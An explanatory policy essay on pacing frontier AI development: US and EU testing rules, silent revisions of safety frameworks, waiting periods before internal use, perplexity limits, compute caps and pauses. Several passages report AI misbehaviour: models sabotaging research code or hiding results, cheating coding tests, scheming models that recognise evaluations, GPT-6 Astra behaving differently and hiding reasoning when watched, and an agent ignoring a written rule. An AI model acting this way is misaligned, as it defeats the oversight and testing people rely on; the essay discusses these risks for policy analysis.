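None of this is law, and the bill is still changing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. The original version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*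 (2026). Her revisions would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the coming effort on AI was still unclear. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce this one if it did not pass before then.

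### What American developers must test before release

The obligations in the proposed FRONTIER Act depend on training compute and on the developer's revenue and spending. Its provisions on reports, audits and assessments don't list tests that a model must pass or make a release wait for an assessor's approval. News reports can give the impression that American law already requires, or is about to require, models to pass official tests. Broadband Breakfast quoted a journalist's view that the bill would make "model-testing" requirements uniform nationwide, and Saxena wrote that it would set obligations according to what a system can do.

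At the start of December 2026, no act of Congress required frontier developers to submit models for testing before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Amodei's November proposal would change this system by introducing independent tests that could lead a government to block a model.

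California law indirectly creates a duty to review models. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. Skipping tests that the framework promises before each major release can break the law, so how much testing the law requires depends on what the developer promises. The developer must also report how far outside evaluators took part, but it may report that none did.

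European requirements are stricter for companies that signed the Code of Practice. In addition to running their own tests, signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the company searched early and found no one suitable. An American signatory may have to arrange outside tests to sell a model in Europe that it could release at home without them.

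### When developers rewrite their own triggers

Much of this depends on frameworks that the companies write and can change. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the trigger of a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further training with Risk Reports, due every three to six months. Regular reports have advantages, because they can cover all the company's models and safeguards together and do not depend on a disputed estimate of effective compute.

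The drawback is that a large jump in capability no longer brings the main review forward. Anthropic's four Opus releases of 2026 came six to nine weeks apart, and at that pace one to four new versions could appear between reports. Anthropic also publishes test results with its major releases, which provides some information between reports about public models but less about those it keeps in-house.

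Readers can judge such a change only if they notice it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers' own explanations identify changes to their safety frameworks, the rules companies set for themselves. The study did not examine changes to models, but those rules often determine which model updates get a review.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, or binding force, who was responsible for it, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn of the change and its direction.

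Companies had published an explanation for eight of the twelve pairs (the other four were all xAI's), and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly identified 140 of these changes. For another 134, they mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the particular commitment, and they omitted the remaining 118. The share of silent changes was 64% by the strict measure, which counts the vague mentions as silent, and 30% by the lenient measure, which does not.

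In the second version of its framework, OpenAI added a footnote saying that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below its "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The company's twelve-item changelog did not mention this change. If a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's status, a model fine-tuned from it might too, and several rounds could pass before anyone checked whether the status was still right. The word "ordinarily" does leave OpenAI room to treat an unexpected jump in capability differently.

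Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0. Its own account omitted 27 of them and described another 31 only vaguely. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and Zhu counted changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as weakenings. Without those mixed cases, the share was 70%. The percentages do not show that companies became less safe overall, because a framework can lose many specific promises and still gain useful new ones.

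A larger weakness is that Claude models did the first pass of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu, who also designed the rules, coded the changes independently. The coders agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether a company had announced it fully or only partly. The strict figure of 64% is therefore less reliable than the split between changes that companies at least mentioned and those they didn't. Counting by section of a document instead of by individual commitment also lowers the strict figure to 49%.

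Existing law does little to stop developers from quietly loosening their frameworks. California requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework with a justification within 30 days, and the European Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company could satisfy either with a general explanation that doesn't mention the specific commitment it loosened. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline would also satisfy this proposal. Applying it to review triggers would take little effort and be worthwhile. A company that stopped measuring from the last reviewed model, or raised its threshold from four times to six, would have to tell the public that it had loosened the rule.

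## The case for a compulsory wait before a new model is used

A review trigger works only if the developer measures its model correctly and someone then judges the result well. A waiting period depends much less on either. Once a covered model exists, a fixed number of days must pass before anyone uses it for a certain purpose, even if every test looks good on the first day. People who disagree about how dangerous the model is can still agree on the date. The drawback is that the rule will delay some harmless models. Supporters mostly think this is justified for one use, building the next model.

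### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could then lengthen the wait substantially.

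Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning for the wait. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, Anthropic has for years used its models to speed up the mathematical operations on its chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next one, without any human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. A ban on all AI assistance would outlaw ordinary programming tools, while a ban on only the extreme case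 might take effect too late. Amodei proposes the wait as a middle course, in which companies could keep using AI for research but would have to wait before using each new model.

He compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which lets operators keep the chain reaction at a steady rate.

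Amodei's wording doesn't specify which model a new one must significantly exceed in capability for the wait to apply. Suppose Larkfield is a year behind the leading company and finishes a model that matches the leader's current one. If the law compared it with Larkfield's own previous model, Larkfield would have to wait. If the comparison were with the best model anywhere, Larkfield could use it for research at once and catch up faster. Lawmakers might want to allow that for the sake of competition, or they might not. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, so lawmakers have no draft to debate yet.

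### Anthropic's 14-day trial and its pretraining delay

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to develop later models. Work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), security and safety is exempt. On the first day, an engineer could use the new model to find holes in the company's network, but not to design a more efficient way to train its successor. Amodei calls the arrangement an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, The Straits Times reports.

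Fourteen days is between a fifth and a third of the time between Anthropic's Opus releases in 2026, which came six to nine weeks apart. The 90-day wait that Amodei recommends for everyone would be far more disruptive. If each of those models had counted as significantly more capable, and if release dates roughly tracked the end of training, each new Opus would have come out under that wait before researchers could use the previous one.

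If a compulsory wait binds only the developer's own staff, the developer can sell the model during the wait, and a rival can use it for research that the developer's staff cannot use it for. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish these internal-only waits from "uniform" ones, which also cover models available outside the company. Under one definition they offer, a company with a three-month lag could use only AI, whoever made it, that is no more capable than what the company itself had trained three months earlier.

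Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is separate from the 14-day rule, which applies after the company finishes each model. Anthropic has postponed the run from November by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. The company said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from making models more capable to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards during the pause, and that more than 100 other employees were also moving. The company began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes the weights harder to steal, and started replacing outside software components with its own. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued,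 and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up some of the lost time.

The Tech Trenches blogger objects that nobody can confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so, as the blogger concedes, Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards his proposed law.

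### Why the rule targets AI research

A model that does AI research can help make the next model better, whereas one that answers customers' questions usually doesn't. The improved model can then do the same research faster. If that continues, a company may go through several generations in the time it once needed for one, leaving less time to examine each.

Faults can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that internal models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors. A capable enough model could sabotage the code that researchers use for experiments, alter numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer people towards dead ends. A wait may slow the whole process, and it may also give testers time to find an untrustworthy model before it has influenced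 the next one. Even a short wait that barely slowed the process could be worthwhile if it gave testers that time.

Delaying public release does neither of these things if the company's researchers already have the model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the gap widens between what the company has and what everyone else can see.

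The case for urgency rests largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data, including training compute, staffing and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

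The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

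METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (That is what results from counting 80% of a doubling on a ratio scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.)

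The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

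Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls in October, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

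Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. AI seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably, but the figure of two seems too uncertain to base a rule on.

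The effect of a waiting period depends mostly on how researchers use the models. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and that fully autonomous work contributes less, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. People who use an assistant can keep using the previous version for two months. The speed-up METR measured comes from all of Anthropic's AI use, and a waiting period withholds only the newest model, so most of the speed-up would remain during the wait.

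### Wang's design

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026), published two and a half weeks before Amodei's essay, describes a stricter and more detailed rule. Under this rule, a developer may use a new checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after it files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. Wang published the proposal on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and stressed that the views were her own, not her employer's.

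A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights. If the developer changes even one weight, the hash no longer matches, so the developer cannot complete the wait with one model and then start using another. The auditor does not need a copy of the model to check this.

Wang would start with a 10-day wait and perhaps raise it to 90 days, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to appear. She mentions groups of agents working together, very long tasks, and memory that carries over between sessions. A model whose behaviour changes only after three weeks on a project, for example, could pass any 10-day test.

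The rule applies to families of models, and a family includes every checkpoint from training. A family is covered as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. As with a cumulative baseline for review triggers, a developer cannot avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Models below a fixed level of capability are exempt, however much they improve on their predecessors. A developer faces a penalty if it says a family isn't covered and later finds that it is, though Wang does not specify the penalty.

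Wang's rule, like any waiting period, delays each new model but doesn't reduce how often new models come into use. If Larkfield files a checkpoint every week, its staff will get a new one every week whether the wait is 10 days or 90.

Training continues during the wait. Wang considered pausing the next checkpoint's training too, but decided against it for two reasons. If submitting a checkpoint for testing stopped the training run, developers would submit as few as possible, and testers would see less of how the model was developing. A halt would also create what she calls an algorithmic overhang. Researchers would keep inventing better training methods during the halt and then apply them all at once, so the next model would be a bigger jump than any single step without the halt.

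Her exception is probably necessary anyway. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so it literally helps to produce its own successor with every round. A rule against this would stop ordinary training. But under the exception, if testers find a serious fault on day 60, Larkfield may have spent those 60 days and a great deal of money training further from the faulty checkpoint, and its managers will not want to discard that work.

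Wang's rule would allow only tests of the new model itself, so it would block far more than Anthropic's trial does. Under the trial, alignment researchers can use the new model as a research assistant from the first day, and the reported terms don't bar other staff from using it for unrelated work.

### How much a wait slows the sequence

The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. Assume that work on each generation can start only after the previous one is finished and has cleared the wait. If building takes *T* days and the wait is *W* days, there can be 365 ÷ (*T* + *W*) generations a year. With a 60-day build, that is 6.1 with no wait, 4.9 with a 14-day wait, 3.0 with a 60-day wait and 2.4 with a 90-day wait.

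| Days to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 60-day wait cuts the number of generations by a quarter when each takes six months to build, and by about 86% when each takes ten days. Even if building took no time, a company could not produce more than 6.1 generations a year. The best argument for a waiting period as a speed limit is that it slows development little while people still do much of the work, but limits it tightly in the situation that worries Amodei most, when models build their successors quickly and without help.

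These figures are upper bounds on the effect, because research continues during the wait. Suppose Larkfield's researchers work three-quarters as fast with the old model as they would with the new one. In a 60-day wait they complete 45 days' worth of work on the next generation, and need only 15 more days once they can use the new model. The generation takes 75 days instead of 120, so they complete 4.9 generations a year instead of 3.0. In general, the wait adds *W*(1 − *r*) days, where *r* is the relative speed with the older model, as long as the work is not finished before the wait ends.

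The value of *r* depends on how much better the new model is. If the improvement is modest, *r* is close to one and the wait adds little time. If researchers work only a quarter as fast without the new model, a 60-day wait adds 45 days. The rule therefore has the most effect after a large jump, which is when reviewers would most want the time.

A strict cap on updates per year would limit the sequence more directly than a minimum delay, which is what Amodei's speed limit and Wang's rule both set. If a law let each company bring a more capable model into its AI research only three times a year, that limit would hold however much the work overlapped. A wait would have the same effect only if Larkfield did nothing during each 60-day delay, which is unrealistic.

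Besides holding up urgent fixes, a cap would encourage Larkfield to make each of its three models as large a step as possible. Three models that each double effective compute multiply it by 8, while three that each quadruple it multiply it by 64, and the cap treats both the same. A wait creates less of this pressure because several checkpoints can wait at the same time. A cap would also let a model begin work on its successor an hour after training ended, if Larkfield was still under its limit. A law could combine a short wait for every covered model with a generous yearly maximum, although the maximum would need some way to allow safer replacements.

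### What the AI Futures Project predicts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland used it to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposal on two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could automate AI research so fully that Lifland and colleagues think a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, later milestone is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

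| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay, which does not stop other research, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. All of these figures are medians, and the 60- to 90-day estimates come from wide distributions.

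The assumptions favour the waiting period. The first row assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law could hardly be in force by then, and Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use smaller improvements without waiting. The estimate for 14 days assumes the rule stays in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

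Gould and Bostock ran the same group's model for an even later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These results are consistent with Lifland's. In this model, a wait delays full automation of AI research by roughly the length of the wait, and superintelligence by a little more than twice that, because a slower start means less capable models do the later work.

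The answer is very different if generations cannot overlap. If full automation were six 60-day generations away and each had to wait for the previous one, five 60-day waits would add 300 days. If researchers could work three-quarters as fast with the older model during the waits, the delay would be only 75 days. That is close to Lifland's two months, but the three-quarters figure is invented, so the agreement proves little. The calculation does show that much of the disagreement over waiting periods depends on how useful the older model still is.

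There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the forecasts. Gould and Bostock do not provide independent support, because they used the AI Futures model. AI Futures also changed its dates sharply after METR's report. Even its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The dates moved this far in response to one heavily redacted report, so they could move again. The estimated delays may be steadier than the dates, because they come from the difference between two runs of the model, but they still depend on the model's assumption about how quickly AI speeds up research.

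Even if the estimates are right, they support different conclusions. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that his 60-day wait would gain about four months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He still welcomes the proposal, but recommends a longer wait and thinks the 14-day version is useful practice. The AI Futures Project has elsewhere suggested a lag of nine months. Lifland and Dean think a cap on the share of computing power spent on making models more capable would be about as good as a wait, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

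The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the first 60 to 90 days. Companies would already have the necessary records and habits, and extending a rule is usually quicker than passing one. However, an agency that could extend the wait would also come under pressure to shorten it, especially if a foreign company seemed to be catching up.

Judging the pretraining delay by whether it postponed a milestone understates its value. Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment, and a company can fix 18,000 security issues without slowing its research much. A better test is whether the fixes made Anthropic's model weights harder to steal.

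### Who decides what counts as safety work

Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on a distinction between research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, and Anthropic itself decides which is which. The blog Tech Trenches compares this arrangement to the written instructions its writer gives his coding agents, one of which twice ignored a rule in capital letters. He notes that Amodei did not mention anyone checking compliance with the 14-day rule, recording which jobs used the new model, or publishing such a record.

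Even an honest company would find it hard to separate safety work from capability work. Suppose Larkfield's new model sometimes passes coding tests by cheating, and on day three the safety team uses the model to design a training method that prevents this. The work clearly makes the model more trustworthy, but it also makes every later model better at coding, because training no longer rewards fake solutions. Work on understanding a model's internal calculations could likewise reveal an unreliable component to fix or an inefficient one to speed up. The capability team is not allowed to use the model on day six, but the reported terms do not stop it from reading what the safety team discovered with it on day five.

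Amodei replies, according to Tech Trenches, that an evaluator could judge the boundary. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, so it would not need a new institution for this. But Mowshowitz, reviewing the same essay, says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who sees only a project's title and a short description could mistakenly approve a great deal of capability research. Outsiders would also face problems in confirming the wait itself, such as proving when training ended.

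Removing the exemption would make the rule clearer but probably worse. Safety researchers would have to study the new model without its help, and they would lose the one advantage the 14 days give them, a better tool than the capability team has. Wang's narrower exemption is a reasonable compromise for a law because an auditor can recognise a safety test of a particular checkpoint more easily than a research project with a safety purpose. However, safety teams would have to do the rest of their work with the older model.

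A company that keeps the broader exemption could at least classify its projects before training ends, when nobody yet knows how useful the new model will be. If Anthropic published a redacted list of exempt projects after each 14-day period, lawmakers would have real borderline cases to draw on when writing a definition.

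## The case for limiting something other than frequency

Some people think the number and spacing of updates are the wrong things to regulate, because fifty updates in a year may all be harmless while a single one may help people make biological weapons. They would instead limit how capable a model may become, limit how much computing power a company may use to improve it, or ban work on more capable models. Others would oversee the company as a whole instead of each model it makes.

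### Capability thresholds

This approach builds on the if-then commitments that Karnofsky recommends in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model reaches a specified capability and the promised protections aren't ready, the developer must delay deployment or development. In the main example, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is ensuring that consumers can't easily get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does, and a developer whose models never reach the threshold loses almost nothing.

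Amodei's fifth principle would make this idea law by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values. His September essay described a similar system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a threshold, the company would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it, according to NDTV Profit. The best argument for this approach is that it slows a company only when its safety work has fallen behind.

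OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have similarly proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass humans, which would rise in steps as companies showed that they could handle the risks of each step. UA.News points out that their statement does not explain what government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI already writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

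A threshold would remove the need to cap the number of updates, but someone would still have to decide when to test. Suppose Larkfield must add protections before its model scores 70% on an official test of weapons knowledge. The last tested version scored 61%, and each monthly update adds two points. The fifth update would bring the score above 70%, but if the next test is due after twelve updates, customers could use an unprotected model for seven months. If Larkfield instead tests every version before anyone uses it, it can update as often as it likes without adding to this particular danger.

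### Pachocki's proposed limit

Most thresholds apply to dangers that people have anticipated. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general measure on 22 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes him suggesting common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

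Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, reverses the sign, and averages the results over the whole text:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tokens, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token at position *i*, and *L* is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Lower scores are better. The middle column below shows e^(−*L*), the model's typical probability for the correct token.

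| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | More major abilities, of an unknown kind |

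Pachocki's strongest argument is that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for them. A test for biological weapons knowledge cannot detect an unrelated danger, but a general limit could stop a developer before that danger caused harm. He also thinks AI research could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, probably faster than monitoring can improve.

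OpenAI's chief scientist wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before passing it, then set further limits the same way. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not name the first limit or say when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not a ceiling he proposed.

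The scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. The one that divides the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.80, and the one that divides it into 200 longer tokens scores 1.00. That gap is more than twice the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix the token problem, but companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

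The larger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training done after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. A perplexity limit could have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the weakness and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

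Perplexity still has an advantage over counting computing power, since it would reflect a better pretraining method even if the developer used no extra chips. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Such a limit might replace a frequency rule for new base models, because companies build few of them and could measure each one during training. It could not replace a frequency rule for later updates. Larkfield, for example, could stay at 0.80 all year while giving its model new tools and training it every week to carry out longer tasks.

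### Caps on research computing

The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use to make their models more capable. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide. For that purpose, the total effort a company spends on progress matters more than how many updates it divides that effort into.

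Suppose Larkfield spends 60% of its computing power on research and training and the rest on serving customers. A law that capped research and training at 20% of computing power would cut them to a third of their former level. Larkfield could still sell its existing models to as many people as it liked, and could use the freed chips to serve them. It would also gain nothing by splitting a large training run into small ones, because twelve runs using one unit of computing power each would count the same as one run using twelve.

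Amodei thinks companies may find limits on the computers used for training easier to circumvent than assessments of a model's behaviour, according to NDTV Profit. One difficulty is that research can look like serving customers, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time answering questions or attempting tasks, as it does for customers. Cursor also trains its models on what happens when customers use them. A regulator would have to decide how much of that use counts as research.

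More efficient methods would also weaken the cap. If Larkfield's methods became three times as efficient, the 20% share would provide as much effective compute as the original 60% had. The regulator would then have to lower the cap or accept a return to the old pace. But researchers usually need to train models to find out which methods work, so the cap would slow the discovery of better ones.

A cap could replace a frequency limit if the only purpose is to slow progress, but it would not protect people from a particular bad update. Connecting a model to a new tool uses almost no research computing, and a short round of training can remove its safeguards. Larkfield could make either change while staying well under the cap, so it would still need a review trigger.

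### Proof of safety or a count of chips

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, while the AI Futures Project has argued the opposite in its post "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". Their disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can yet show convincingly that a very capable model is safe.

Lifland expects decisions to block models to involve contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is still immature. But he supports giving the government that power because he trusts companies even less to judge the risks of their own work. A compute cap avoids some of these judgments, since an inspector has to establish what the chips are doing, which is already difficult, but not how the model would behave if nobody appeared to be watching.

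*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* explains why proof may be hard to get. A developer might reasonably believe that a model is probably safe and still be unable to show that it almost certainly is. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, meaning it works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. To lower that estimate to 0.25%, Larkfield would need evidence about 100 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a scheming one.

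Ordinary tests may provide much weaker evidence. If a scheming model recognises half its tests and behaves well only in those, while an honest model always behaves well, the honest model is just twice as likely to pass any one test. One pass then lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to about 11%. More tests help only if the model does not recognise them too.

The recognition rate in this example is close to that of GPT-6 Astra, which could tell around half the time that it was being tested, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The case shows that a requirement to gather evidence achieves little if the company may go ahead when the evidence is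 inconclusive, though it doesn't show that Astra was dangerous.

The case for Amodei's approach is that a cap treats careful and careless companies alike. Both could keep improving dangerous models, only more slowly, and neither would be allowed more computing power for making its models safer. A threshold is tied directly to the danger and gives companies a reason to improve their safety methods.

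That advantage depends on whether the agency can recognise good evidence. If it cannot, a strict agency will block every model above the threshold, which amounts to a pause, and a lenient one will approve models on weak evidence. So for now, the AI Futures Project has the stronger argument when the danger is a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Thresholds look more practical for narrower dangers, such as giving weapons advice to a novice, because testers can check directly whether the safeguards keep people from getting the information.

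### A pause while governments negotiate

The AI Futures Project's first choice goes further than a cap. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. The group's August plan would extend a temporary pause to models used only inside companies. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their chips to run existing models instead of training new ones.

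The group's longer-term proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a pause of a couple of years agreed with China. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and economic growth, even without more capable models, if companies built enough data centres to use it widely. This is probably the best argument for accepting the drawbacks of a pause, but the same article expresses doubt that world leaders would set aside politics and self-interest to agree to one.

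Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. His answer would distinguish his worry about rivals from his belief that development should continue in any case.

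In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so researchers could not have learned much about those risks by studying them. He thinks extra time is more valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. Supporters of a pause could use the same argument, since researchers could keep studying existing models during it.

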